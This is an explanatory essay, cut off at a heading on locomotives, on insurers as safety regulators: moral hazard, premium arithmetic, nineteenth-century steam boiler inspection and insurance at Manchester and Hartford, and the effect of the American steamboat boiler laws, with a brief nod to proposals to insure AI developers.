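# Insurers as safety regulators, from steam boilers to fire codes, and whether AI fits the precedent

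## How insurance can make people more careful or less

An insurance company promises to pay for a loss, such as a burned factory or the damages owed to an injured stranger, in return for a fixed payment called the premium. Because the company pays for losses, it may have reason to prevent them. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, some insurers inspected steam boilers, tested electrical goods and wrote fire codes for this reason. Legal scholars call the practice regulation by insurance, and some now propose it for companies that develop artificial intelligence. But insurance can also make people less careful, because they have less to fear from an accident if someone else will pay for their losses. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on how an insurer makes its money.

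### Pooling and the premium

A factory worth $1,000,000 with a 1 percent chance of burning down in any year has an expected loss (the probability of a loss times its size) of $10,000 a year. In any one year, though, its owner loses either nothing or the full $1,000,000. An insurer with 10,000 such factories expects about 100 fires a year, and if the factories burn independently of one another, the number will fall between 80 and 120 in roughly nineteen years out of twenty. An insurer with only 100 factories expects one fire a year, but in about one year in thirteen it will have three or more. Combining many risks in this way is called pooling. The uncertainty in the average loss shrinks with the square root of the number of policies, so an insurer with a large pool can charge little more than the expected loss and still be nearly sure of paying its claims.

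This arithmetic fails if losses are even slightly dependent on one another. Suppose that when one factory burns, the chance that any other burns in the same year rises from 1 percent to 2, perhaps because they all bought the same faulty wire. The average loss per factory will then typically differ from its expected value by about $10,000, as much as the expected value itself, and insuring more factories won't reduce the gap. Losses that strike many policyholders at once from one cause are called correlated losses. Insurers pass on part of such risks by buying insurance of their own, known as reinsurance. The law professor Kenneth Abraham says in *Risk Aversion, Insurance Insurance, and the Limits of Regulation* (2015) that this helps only so much, because reinsurers almost never take the whole of a risk, and if every insurer covers the same unpredictable danger, they may all fail together.

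People buy insurance at more than their expected loss because they prefer a small certain cost to a large uncertain one. The insurer needs the difference. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2014), a professional body for those who calculate the price of property and liability cover, teaches that a premium must equal losses, the cost of handling claims, underwriting expenses and profit. (Underwriting is deciding whether to insure a risk, on what conditions and at what price.) With inspection set apart from the other expenses, the formula is:

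premium = (probability of loss × size of loss) + cost of inspection + loading

The loading covers administration, claims handling and profit. If the factory's insurer spends $1,000 a year on inspection and needs a loading of $4,000, the premium is $15,000. Over many years the insurer pays out about 67 percent of its premiums in claims, a proportion called the loss ratio.

An insurer that does not know the probability of a loss will add a surcharge to cover the uncertainty. Abraham notes that the surcharge makes the insurer less likely to go bankrupt but also makes the policy less attractive, and for some risks there is no price that both insurer and buyer will accept. Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, lists the usual criteria for an insurable risk: the insured units are many, similar and independent; losses are accidental and definite in time, place, amount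 and cause; the chance of loss can be calculated; and the premium is affordable. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, treats these criteria as matters of degree.

### What a policy does to the buyer's care

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. The phrase comes from the insurance trade, and the earliest use Baker found for *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (1996) was in an American fire insurance guide of 1862. Insurers of that period used it for both applicants of bad character and contracts that tempted people of good character. Aetna instructed its agents in an 1867 guide that "the insured should never make money by a loss". A shopkeeper with $5,000 of unsaleable stock and an $8,000 policy, for example, has little reason to prevent a fire. Insurers would charge more for a wooden building than for a brick one, but they would not sell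 a policy at any price to an applicant they distrusted.

Economists later explained the problem by incentives rather than character. They argue that even an honest owner spends less on prevention as insurance covers more of the loss. Trout therefore treats the policy limit, the most an insurer will pay, as the main influence on the size of this effect. Baker objects that the economists' model assumes that money can make up for the loss, that the insured person controls the risk, and that insurers do nothing to reduce the incentive. The first objection is strong for injuries, since few workers will be careless with a saw because a policy would pay for a lost hand, but it is much weaker for property such as a warehouse.

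The effect of insurance on care depends partly on whose loss the policy covers. First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own losses, and liability insurance covers what the policyholder must pay to others it has harmed. Marine and fire insurance, both first-party, dominated for most of the nineteenth century (Abraham 2005, *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention*). Liability insurance reached the United States from Britain only in the 1880s, at first to protect employers against claims by their workers. Lawyers had long been suspicious of anything resembling it. In an 1823 treatise, Willard Phillips thought that a contract protecting a man from the results of his own negligence could only harm the community. Courts later accepted that liability insurance need not make people less careful, because an insurer could charge riskier customers more.

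The old suspicion of liability insurance was partly justified. People who injure themselves suffer in ways no policy pays for, which keeps them somewhat careful. Liability insurance covers harm to others, so Trout expects moral hazard to be worse there. A liability insurer pays only when the law holds its customer responsible, so it can also save money by helping the customer avoid blame, for example by keeping damaging evidence out of court, without preventing any accidents.

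But liability insurance can make one kind of injurer more careful, the judgment-proof company. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it may cause, so they do not fully deter it. Imagine a firm with $1 million in assets and a 1 percent yearly chance of doing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the firm can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $10,000. It will turn down a $100,000 precaution that would remove the danger entirely. If the firm had a $50 million policy priced by risk, the premium would exceed $500,000 a year until it took the precaution. The firm would never buy such a policy voluntarily, which is why Trout holds that this remedy needs a law requiring insurance. The remedy also needs an insurer that can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution.

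Insurers who cannot tell careful customers from careless ones face adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers tend to be the keenest to buy. If half the factories have a 0.5 percent chance of fire and half a 1.5 percent chance, a single premium of $15,000 is no more than the expected loss of the second group but three times that of the first. Some careful owners will go without insurance. As they leave, the average expected loss among the remaining customers rises from $10,000 toward $15,000, the premium rises too, and more careful owners drop out. Fear of ruin keeps many careful owners insured anyway, which is one reason insurance markets survive.

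### The insurer's tools

Insurers fight moral hazard and adverse selection with much the same set of tools. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, and Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, drew up overlapping lists of them. The main ones are these:

- Pricing by risk: the insurer charges less to customers who take precautions or have few claims, so that care saves them money.
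- Deductibles: the policyholder pays the first part of every loss and so keeps a reason to avoid it. Policy limits do the same at the top end.
- Inspection: an engineer visits before the policy starts and at intervals afterwards, looks for defects and tells the owner how to put them right.
- Conditions of cover: the policy demands certain precautions, and the insurer can reject a claim if the owner neglected them. An exclusion goes further and removes a kind of loss from cover, which leaves the whole of that risk with the policyholder.
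- Refusal: the insurer turns the customer away. This bites hardest where the law, or a lender, will not let a business operate uninsured.
- Research: insurers pool their claims records and pay for tests of materials and designs. American car insurers fund an institute that crashes new cars and publishes ratings.
- Lobbying for law: insurers press governments to make a precaution compulsory, as American car insurers did with airbags. The law then binds every rival's customers too.

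Some of these work partly by teaching. An owner may not know whether sprinklers are worth their cost until an insurer quotes a price with them and a price without. The owner can then decide for that building, whereas a government rule would usually demand the same of everyone. Insurers' advice is also more believable than most because, as Baker and Swedloff observe, insurers in effect "bond" what they recommend. If a loss follows, the insurer pays whether its advice was good or bad, while a consultant's client would have to prove negligence.

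### When prevention pays the insurer

It is not obvious that a company selling protection against fire should want fewer fires. In the long run premiums follow losses, and nobody would pay for fire insurance in a world where nothing burned. Part of the answer is timing. As Ben-Shahar and Logue explain in a condensed version of their article published by the Cato Institute, once the customer has paid the premium, every loss that does not happen is money the insurer keeps. Before the sale, an insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can insist on it, offer a lower price and win business. But prevention costs money too, and an insurer that pays for it will gain only if:

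cost of prevention < fall in probability × insured loss × share of the saving the insurer keeps

If rewiring the $1,000,000 factory in the earlier example costs $10,000 and cuts the yearly chance of fire from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the expected saving is $5,000 a year, or $25,000 over five years. If the insurer pays for the work and keeps charging the old yearly premium of $15,000 for all five years, it keeps the whole saving and gains an expected $15,000 after the cost of the rewiring. It would break even if it kept 40 percent of the saving.

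If a rival enters after the first year, it will see a well-wired factory with an expected loss of $5,000, add the same $1,000 for inspection and $4,000 for loading, and offer a policy for $10,000. The first insurer has by then recovered $5,000 of its outlay. To recover the rest over the remaining four years, it would have to charge $11,250 a year, and the owner would leave. If it matches the rival's price, it keeps the customer but none of the later savings. Either way it gets only one-fifth of the total savings, so the right-hand side of the rule comes to $5,000 and the rewiring loses money. An insurer that foresees this will not pay for the rewiring, even though the work costs $10,000 and prevents $25,000 of expected damage.

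If an insurer pays to rewire a factory and a rival then undercuts it, the owner gets the saving through lower premiums. The rewiring can still happen under competition if the owner pays for it, but the owner must know about the danger and have the cash, and insurers must be able to see the improvement and price it. Where those conditions are missing, the structure of the insurance market matters. A monopoly insurer has no rival to undercut it, and Trout cites evidence that monopolists spend more on prevention. A mutual, which is owned by its policyholders, returns the saving to the people who paid for the work, though a member can still insure a newly safe factory elsewhere.

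The rule also covers only insured losses. If the fire would also destroy $2 million of neighbouring houses, but the policy covers only the factory, the insurer leaves the houses out of its calculation.

### Counting the harm that remains

Suppose that without insurance a group of factories would have 100 fires a year. Insurance makes the owners less careful, which adds 10 fires, but the insurers' inspections prevent 30, leaving 80. Trout calls this drop from 100 to 80 the net regulatory effect, meaning the harm insurers prevent minus the harm moral hazard adds. If the inspections had prevented only 5 fires, there would have been 105, and insurance would have increased harm overall even though the inspections helped. Insurers can reduce harm only where owners were already taking too little care, for example because they were judgment-proof or underrated the danger. Owners who already bore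 the full cost of their fires and judged the risk correctly would be no safer with a policy and might become less careful.

Trout cites work by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, who found strong signs of moral hazard when American drivers took up car insurance, and by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, who found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became about 30 percent safer. These results are compatible because the monitored drivers were already insured. The 30 percent therefore corresponds to the fall from 110 fires to 80, and part of it may only reverse carelessness that insurance caused. The monitored drivers were also safer than average to begin with, as people who volunteer for inspection tend to be, so simply comparing inspected with uninspected customers would further overstate the insurer's effect. Scholars still disagree about how often insurance leaves less harm than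 there would have been without it. This question applies to boilers, factories and cities as much as to AI.

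## Steam boilers: inspection paid for out of the premium

In 1896 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, the first boiler insurer in the United States, collected $910,054 in premiums and paid out $87,078 in claims, according to P. Henry Woodward's *Insurance in Connecticut* (1897). Its loss ratio was therefore less than 10 percent, against 67 percent for the imaginary factory insurer described earlier. Profit explains only part of the difference. Much of the premium paid for engineers to climb into boilers and inspect them. Frank Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (1916), put the cost of inspection at about half of a boiler insurer's premium income and thought that more than half should be spent on it.

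### Why boilers burst

A steam boiler is a closed iron vessel, partly full of water, with a fire under it or in a tube running through it. Under pressure the water gets hotter than it could in an open pan. If the shell tears, the pressure drops, and some of the water turns to steam at once and keeps driving the pieces apart. In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), Edward Marten, chief engineer to a boiler insurer in the English Midlands, compared the effect of each cubic foot of water in a boiler working at 60 pounds per square inch to that of a pound of gunpowder. He had collected records of more than a thousand explosions and found that the boiler had usually grown too weak for its ordinary pressure. The violence of the explosions had made many people suspect a stranger cause, such as steam breaking down into explosive gases, and a jury at Leicester reached a verdict along those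 lines as late as 1866.

He feared corrosion most, because nobody can thicken a plate once it has thinned. Water leaking from a joint would sit between the iron and the surrounding brickwork and corrode the plate out of sight. At Sheffield in 1865, a plate blew out after a leaking repair had thinned it to an eighth of an inch in about eighteen months. One owner covered a set of boilers with ashes to keep the heat in, and the damp ashes made the tops dangerously thin in less than two years. Impure water from mines and chemical works corroded boilers from the inside.

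Hard water leaves a mineral crust called scale in a boiler. Chips of scale fall to the bottom and keep the water away from the plate over the fire. The plate then overheats, softens and sags into a pocket. A boiler at Dudley burst this way in 1864 after only six weeks without cleaning. Its plate had stretched from half an inch thick to about a sixteenth.

Low water has the same effect on any fire-heated plate it leaves uncovered. The iron softens and gives way under the usual pressure. Many engineers believed that cold water entering the red-hot boiler caused the explosion, but experimenters had deliberately let cold water into red-hot boilers more than once without an explosion.

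The fourth common cause was tampering with the safety valve, a weighted lid that should lift and release steam before the pressure becomes dangerous. Attendants who wanted more steam tied it down or added weight to it. In one of Marten's cases, somebody had fastened three bricks to the valve's lever and lit the fires early to build up pressure overnight for the morning's work.

An inspector who comes a few times a year has a good chance of finding corrosion and scale, which build up over weeks or years and leave marks. But he can miss a water level that falls and recovers in an afternoon, or a valve that someone ties down and then unties before the visit. Marten recorded 219 explosions in the United Kingdom between June 1866 and June 1870, which killed 315 people, and sorted them by who might have prevented them. He attributed 95 to faulty construction or repair, 62 to faults that only a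 periodical examination would reveal, 54 to faults that a careful attendant should have prevented, and 8 to outside or uncertain causes. He claimed that periodical examination would have detected nearly all of these faults. An inspector might well have caught most of those in the first two groups, which account for 157 explosions, or 72 percent. But the claim is generous to inspection, Marten's own trade, because most of the third group were cases of low water or excess pressure, which can arise between visits.

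Hartford's own records show the same division. The company published a yearly count of defects in its journal, *The Locomotive*, and Fitch reprinted the one for 1915. Its inspectors found 178,992 defects that year and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. The table combines some of Fitch's headings.

| Defect found in 1915 | Cases | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale and sediment | 69,481 | 3,520 | 5% |
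| Corrosion and grooving | 31,433 | 2,101 | 7% |
| Defective tubes or flues | 15,156 | 6,683 | 44% |
| Pressure gauges defective or missing | 7,998 | 1,090 | 14% |
| Safety valves overloaded or defective | 3,150 | 856 | 27% |
| Low water | 412 | 118 | 29% |
| All others | 51,362 | 7,709 | 15% |

Low water made up about 0.2 percent of the defects that Hartford's inspectors found, but it had caused about a tenth of the explosions Marten counted. The comparison is rough because the counts come from different countries and are almost fifty years apart, but inspectors evidently saw little of a danger that came and went. According to Woodward, the worst accidents among Hartford's policyholders happened when the regular engineer fell ill and a novice took over for the day.

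Inspectors could also choose the wrong method. In the hydraulic test, an engineer fills the boiler with water and pumps the pressure above its working level to see whether any part fails. Marten thought this useful for checking the workmanship of a new boiler, but he had known badly corroded old ones to withstand twice their working pressure. A boiler at Durham with a normal working pressure of 30 pounds passed a test at 69. Six months later it exploded, killing one person and throwing most of its shell 230 yards. Marten considered it much safer to examine every part of a boiler, inside and out, at short intervals, and he wanted owners to build flues wide enough for a man to get through.

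Even a well-made, well-kept boiler could explode. American Machinist described one that did so while running at its usual pressure of 90 pounds. The explosion killed the fireman and Patrick Shields, a Hartford inspector who had been in the room for no more than five minutes.

### From Manchester to Hartford

Boiler inspection came before boiler insurance. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, steam users held a public meeting and formed the Manchester Steam Users' Association, which Fitch dates to 1855. According to the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association*, the engineer William Fairbairn had proposed the scheme, and its members included cotton manufacturers, metal founders and saw mills. Each member paid a subscription, and the association's engineers examined the member's boiler and either certified it as safe or issued a report condemning it.

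If a certified boiler exploded, the association owed its owner nothing, though an engineer who passed a bad boiler might lose his reputation. Fitch suggests that the lack of a payout may have prompted a new Manchester firm to begin selling inspection together with a policy that paid for explosions in 1859. The bookseller Elton Engineering Books, in *Steam Boiler Assurance Company*, calls it the first boiler insurer in the world. (Fitch lists a firm founded that year as Vulcan, apparently a later name for the same firm.) Its chief engineer, Robert Longridge, had held the same post at the association. By the early 1870s the firm insured nearly 20,000 boilers. A competitor, the National Boiler Insurance Company, had opened in 1864.

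The Polytechnic Club, a discussion group that a few young men formed in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1857, often debated boiler explosions, and its members had heard of the Manchester association. None of them worked in insurance, but the town was full of insurers, and the members proposed adding a guarantee to the inspection. Woodward says that this would give both parties "a pecuniary interest in the safety of the boiler". As far as he knew, nobody had tried it before. The Civil War delayed the plan, and the British put the idea into practice first. The Hartford company obtained its charter in June 1866.

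Hardly anyone wanted its policies. The first president tried to resign after a few weeks, directors sold their shares, and the board seriously discussed closing. People in the town asked what Hartford would insure next. In September 1867 the board turned to Jeremiah Allen, a former teacher and fire insurance adjuster who had taken a leading part in the club's debates. He spent years travelling to persuade owners one at a time. In his first year he started *The Locomotive*, which published investigations of individual explosions and by 1897 had a monthly circulation of 32,000. The company had 2,500 boilers in its care by early 1869 and about 62,000 by 1897, when it employed 225 inspectors.

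### One policy from inspection to claim

Fitch gives an example from the early years, a plant with two boilers working at 80 pounds. Its owner wanted $750 of cover on each boiler and $2,500 on the machinery and buildings, or $4,000 in all.

Hartford sent an inspector before agreeing to insure a boiler. He could examine the outside, the gauges and the safety valve while the boiler was working, but he had to wait until it was cold and empty to get inside. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* (1869) includes a company report for February of that year. Hartford's inspectors examined 332 boilers that month, made 261 external and 84 internal examinations, and used the hydraulic test on 18. They found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous. Twenty-two safety valves carried too much weight, and three of those no longer worked. In one boiler, an inspector tapped a corroded plate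 with his hammer and the hammer went through. According to the report, inspectors had found many similar cases in places where the law already required yearly inspections, because it called only for the hydraulic test.

Repairs came next, and Hartford said it had not insured any boiler until it was in good order. That month it condemned four boilers as beyond repair, and the owners were replacing them. Hartford barred its officers and employees from having a financial interest in boilers or their fittings, which gave it some protection against the suspicion that it condemned boilers to create sales.

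The inspector's findings influenced the pressure that Hartford would allow, and the premium depended on that pressure. At 80 pounds, the owner in Fitch's example paid 1 percent of the sum insured, or $40 a year. For certain higher pressures, the rate rose in steps to 1.5 percent, or $60. An owner who wanted to run the boilers harder therefore had to pay for the extra danger, and could weigh that cost against the extra power. Hartford's founders set these rates using the English companies' limited experience and their own judgment. The smallest premium they would accept was $30 a year.

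The inspector returned at stated intervals while the policy was in force. Hartford also analysed its customers' water in a laboratory, recommended treatments for scale, and drew up plans for new boilers. Woodward says that many large plants built to its plans had recovered their original cost through fuel savings within a few years. If that is true, owners had a financial reason to welcome the inspector, apart from any concern about explosions.

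If a boiler burst, the policy paid up to the amount insured on each item. In a small claim in Providence in February 1869, an inspector examined the ruptured plate, the owner had it repaired at once, and Hartford paid the bill. If one of the two boilers in Fitch's example had wrecked the whole plant, Hartford would have owed at most $750 for that boiler and $2,500 for the machinery and buildings, plus $750 if the second boiler was also destroyed. The owner bore any damage above those limits, as well as the lost production.

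The 1866 charter mentioned only damage to property, so the early company had no financial reason to care whether an explosion killed the fireman. This mattered less in practice because the same explosion could destroy the engine house and kill the fireman, so inspections that protected the property also protected him. Later policies also covered the owner's liability for deaths and injuries.

By 1916 Fitch could offer a formula for the premium that separated the cost of inspection from the cost of claims. Written out, it is:

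premium = $25 × N + L + $2 × M + $0.10 × N × M

N is the number of boilers and M is the cover in thousands of dollars. L adjusts for the district, because inspectors spent more time travelling between boilers in the thinly settled South and West. The first two terms pay for inspection and the company's expenses, and the last two pay for losses. For two boilers and $4,000 of cover, the formula gives $50 for inspection and expenses and $8.80 for losses, a total of $58.80 before the district charge. Ten times as much cover on the same boilers would have cost $138. Most of a small customer's premium therefore paid for inspection and expenses, which cost the same however little cover the customer bought.

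### Small limits and large explosions

Fitch says that until a few years before he wrote, boiler insurers considered about $5,000 the proper average cover per boiler. A total loss at that level would have taken about half a percent of a year's premiums for a company with Hartford's 1896 income, so such a company could absorb the loss if it misjudged any one boiler.

The losses were also fairly independent of one another. Boilers side by side could fail together, as thirty-six did at Shamokin, Pennsylvania, in 1894, but an explosion in one town did not damage boilers in the next. Hundreds of factories might use the same bad design, and Marten knew of sites where one boiler after another had failed for lack of the same strengthening rings. But these failures came at different times, so an insurer that studied the first could act before the rest. The old balloon and wagon boilers had flat or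 hollowed bottoms that flexed with every change of pressure until the joint cracked, and Marten reported in 1870 that nobody was building them any more.

The small limits protected the insurer but left owners exposed. An explosion at Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905 and the fire that followed killed 58 people and caused about $250,000 of property damage. Three boilers that exploded at Milwaukee in 1909 caused about $125,000 in losses. Fitch writes that as the insurers grew richer, they realized that a $5,000 limit was far too small for this danger, which he calls the catastrophe hazard. New state laws on employers' liability and workers' compensation also raised the possible cost of each death. Factories were also replacing two or three boilers with one large one. A premium based on a fixed amount per boiler would then fall by half or two-thirds, although the danger had probably grown.

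Insurers responded by writing policies for several hundred thousand dollars and passing on part of the risk through reinsurance. Fitch approved of this but admitted that he could not price it properly. He considered the catastrophe hazard smaller in boilers than in fire or accident insurance, but boiler premiums were also far smaller, so there was less money to cover a catastrophe. He warned that one accident under a modern policy might push the loss ratio beyond anything in previous experience. He thought insurers could no more forecast such disasters from past ones than they could forecast earthquakes, and he advised them to provide the best inspection possible. His formula addresses the problem only partly, through its charge of ten cents per boiler on each thousand dollars of cover. He called this charge equitable but did not derive it from any record of losses.

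### Seventeen years without an American rival

Hartford was the only boiler insurer in the United States from 1866 to 1883. Trout's argument about monopoly, that an insurer will pay for more prevention if no competitor can undercut it afterwards, applies here with a small change, because boiler insurers normally paid for inspections rather than repairs. Once an inspector had found a boiler sound, that finding stayed useful for some time, since most corrosion takes a year or more to become dangerous. Suppose that Hartford charged $40 and spent $20 of it on inspection. A rival could have approached Hartford's customers just after the inspector's visit, offered the same cover for $25 with no inspection, and probably made a profit for a year or two. Competitors could also read the studies of explosions in Hartford's magazine, *The Locomotive*, without paying for the research.

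Because Hartford had no American rival, an owner who did not want to replace a condemned boiler also could not turn to a more lenient American insurer. The owner could still go without insurance, as most owners probably did in the early years, and this limited what Hartford could charge or demand.

Competition arrived in 1883 with the American Steam Boiler Insurance Company, which Fitch says went out of business after "a brief and somewhat erratic career". According to Haight in *People v. American Steam Boiler Insurance* (1895), a court dissolved the company in November 1893 and appointed a receiver, on the grounds that the company had stopped using its charter. O'Brien, in *People v. American Steam-Boiler Insurance* (1894), noted counsel's statement that the company could pay all its debts and a large dividend to its shareholders, though he could not rely on this because it was missing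 from the formal petition. A second judge in that case wrote that the company was solvent and had decided to pay its obligations and leave the business. None of the judges explained why it left. It may have earned too little, or its shareholders may have wanted their money back. Both explanations are more likely than ruinous claims, and the evidence does not support the idea that the company cut back on inspection and then met a run of explosions.

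The two companies competed on capital as well as price. The American company had $500,000 in capital when Colorado's Superintendent of Insurance admitted it to the state in 1887. Woodward says that Hartford had raised its own capital to the same amount early that year to answer rivals who attracted customers with a show of wealth. Buyers who had seen many insurers fail knew that a promise to pay for an explosion was worth little if the company might not survive to keep it.

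By 1916 thirteen companies sold boiler insurance in the United States, most of them liability insurers that had added it to their other business. Inspection still took about half of the premium, which counts against the view that prevention needs a monopoly. One reason competition did not destroy inspection, according to Fitch, is that an insurer that tried to save on it risked a disproportionate rise in its losses. Another is that customers wanted the inspection for its own sake. If Hartford spent half its premiums on inspection in 1896, as Fitch says the trade did twenty years later, that came to about $455,000, more than five times what it paid in claims. To justify the expense by savings on claims alone, the company would have had to believe that its claims would have been at least six times as high without inspectors. It did not have to justify the expense that way, because owners were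 willing to pay for prevention that the insurer would not have bought to protect itself. Much of the damage lay outside the policy, and as Fitch points out, a manufacturer gains more from preventing an explosion than from a cheque after one.

### Whether insured boilers exploded less often

Accounts of boiler insurance often begin by saying that American boilers were exploding once every four days. HSB, as the Hartford company now calls itself, says on its website that this was almost the rate during the 1850s, but cites no source. Woodward, in an admiring 1897 history of the company, mentions only that newspapers reported explosions almost daily. At the claimed rate, there would have been about 900 explosions in the decade. Marten, who searched for every case he could find, listed only 327 outside Britain for all the years up to June 1866, 263 of them on ships. He knew that his list was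 incomplete, so it does not disprove the claim. He counted 346 explosions abroad in the next four years, or one every 4.2 days, which is close to the claimed rate, but that count covers all foreign countries and a later decade. The similarity may be a coincidence. Until someone produces a count for the 1850s, the figure is best treated as company tradition.

A count of explosions does not measure danger without the number of boilers. Woodward reports that about 0.01 percent of the boilers Hartford insured exploded each year, which for 62,000 boilers means about six explosions, but he gives no rate for uninsured boilers. Marten classified explosions by boiler type and cause but not by whether the owner had insurance. The tables from *The Locomotive* that Fitch reprinted count defects in inspected boilers, with no comparison group.

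Marten's 219 explosions in four years allow a crude comparison with Britain. They come to about 55 a year, among insured and uninsured boilers together. At Hartford's later rate, Britain would have needed roughly 550,000 boilers to have that many explosions, more than 27 times the number the Steam Boiler Assurance Company insured at the time. That looks like far too many boilers, so the British rate in the late 1860s was probably higher than Hartford's in the 1890s. But boiler designs improved over the generation in between, for uninsured boilers as well as insured ones.

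Even a proper comparison within one country and year could mislead, because owners chose whether to insure. Suppose that each year 1 in 10,000 boilers with careful owners exploded, and 5 in 10,000 with careless owners. If only the careful owners bought insurance, the insured boilers would appear five times as safe, even if the inspectors had achieved nothing. Adverse selection might have had the opposite effect, since owners with doubtful boilers had the most to gain from a policy. But Hartford inspected boilers before insuring them and turned bad ones away until their owners had repaired them. If an owner kept using a condemned boiler and it burst, the explosion would count against the uninsured.

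Insured and uninsured boilers also differed in type. Fitch says that locomotive boilers had an exceptionally heavy record of accidents and that most were uninsured. A minimum premium of $30 was a poor bargain for the owner of one small engine, and Marten found that people neglected small portable boilers because they believed hardly any pressure could burst them. Both differences would make uninsured boilers look worse for reasons unrelated to insurance.

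The boilers that inspectors condemned are better evidence that inspection prevented explosions. In 1896 the inspectors reported 12,988 dangerous defects and condemned 663 boilers. About six insured boilers exploded that year, assuming the usual rate. If the condemned boilers had stayed in use and only one in a hundred had burst within the year, the number of explosions would have doubled. Hartford's inspectors decided for themselves what to call dangerous, and the company advertised the totals, so some exaggeration is likely. Some owners would also have noticed the trouble without an inspector. But a boiler plate that a hammer can go through is clearly unsafe, and it is hard to believe that fewer than one in a hundred of the condemned boilers was about to fail.

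Hartford's inspectors kept finding defects, and they classed 9.6 percent of them as dangerous in 1906 and 12.3 percent in 1915. Boilers needed repeated inspection because the iron kept rusting and the water kept leaving scale.

Moral hazard is harder to measure. Marten opposed compulsory government inspection partly because he thought it would take responsibility away from owners, "the natural guardians of the safety of their boilers". He did not ask whether an insurer's inspector might have the same effect. An owner with a fresh certificate and a policy could well have watched the boiler less closely. But the boiler was insured for only $750, and an explosion could also damage the rest of the factory, so the owner still had a good deal to lose.

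## Boiler laws, and how much of the improvement was due to insurers

Boiler explosions per mile travelled by steamboats on America's western rivers fell by about 95 percent between the late 1820s and the 1850s, before the country's first boiler insurer, the Hartford company, opened in 1866. Government inspectors began examining these boats in 1838 and later examined railway locomotives, most of which had no boiler insurance either. Both cases show that safety could improve greatly without insurers.

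### Steamboats

Most American steamboat explosions happened on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 on these western rivers over three decades, against 45 in the rest of the country. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, divided the explosions and deaths on the western rivers by the distance passengers and crew travelled. The table averages their yearly rates for periods before and after federal laws passed in 1838 and 1852.

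| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1825–29 | 4.4 | 23.8 |
| 1833–37 | 2.3 | 22.1 |
| 1839–43 | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| 1848–52 | 0.8 | 10.5 |
| 1853–60 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

Congress passed the first boiler law after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed 151 people. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, but the law set no standard for them to apply. An inspector's only income was the $5 that a boat's owner paid for each inspection, so a strict inspector risked offending the owners who paid him. Inspections were often perfunctory and sometimes fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but injured passengers rarely sued, partly because so many owners had too little money to pay damages.

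The explosion rate more than halved after 1838, but Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of the law once they allowed for the decline already under way. That decline had plenty of other causes. Boilers tended to explode at or near the dock, because the main shaft drove the pump that fed them. When the boat stopped, so did the pump, but the fires kept boiling the water away. In the years before 1852, owners widely adopted the "doctor", a pump that kept working at the dock. Glass water gauges and stronger boiler ends came into use at about the same time.

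Government also paid for research. After an explosion in 1830 killed about 60 people near Memphis, the Treasury gave money to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, whose researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. By 1836 they had disproved the theory of explosive gases that the Leicester jury still believed thirty years later. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew of it until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in an edition of 10,000.

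The second law passed in 1852, a month after the loss of the *Henry Clay*, which had been racing another boat on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. At least seventy people died. Under the law, inspectors, now paid by the government, licensed engineers and pilots and tested each passenger boat's boilers every year with water at one and a half times the working pressure. The law limited working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch and required one safety valve to be kept in a locked case so that nobody could tie it down.

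This law seems to have worked. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward and found that the actual explosion rate was 77 percent below it in 1853 and 42 percent below it in 1860. The average gap was a little under two-thirds, close to the figure from their main regression. But new pumps and gauges were spreading in the same years, and it is hard to separate their effect from the law's with a model fitted to 36 yearly figures. Denault had reached a gloomier conclusion a year earlier. According to Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008), Denault's thesis could not show that the inspection service had reduced the rate of deaths and injuries, and gave most of the credit to federal research on the strength of boiler materials. The 1994 paper by Langlois and colleagues relies on the thesis for its data, so the size of the effect evidently depends a good deal on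 the method.

Langlois and colleagues particularly credit the water-pressure test. Marten distrusted the test only for old boilers, and the average western steamboat was at most about three and a half years old.

The Treasury also made at least one mistake. By 1855 it had put the Evans safety guard, an automatic device meant to warn of an overheating boiler, on hundreds of steamboats. Bernhardt says the guard apparently did not work well, and the boats' engineers opposed it until inspectors quietly dropped it in the early 1860s. Unlike an insurer, an official who backed a bad device did not have to pay when a boiler burst.

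In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana*, grossly overloaded and with a badly repaired boiler, blew up near Memphis. More than 1,700 people died, most of them Union soldiers on their way home from Confederate prisons. Inspectors had the power to stop such a boat, but enforcement was still local. In 1871 Congress put the inspection service under a supervising inspector general and a central board, and provided for boiler plate to be tested and stamped, according to an account in the Maritime History of the Great Lakes archive.

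Meier (1903), in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*, reports that one person died for every 138,700 passengers carried in the first period he lists, which begins in 1858. The rate fell to one in 821,600 in the decade to 1878 and one in 2,347,400 in the decade to 1888. Meier credited "intelligent inspection" for this seventeenfold improvement, but his figures cover accidents of every kind, including fires and sinkings. Escaping steam killed only about 22 of the 150 passengers who died in 1901. The first period may also include the deaths on the *Sultana*, which would exaggerate the later improvement.

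### Locomotives

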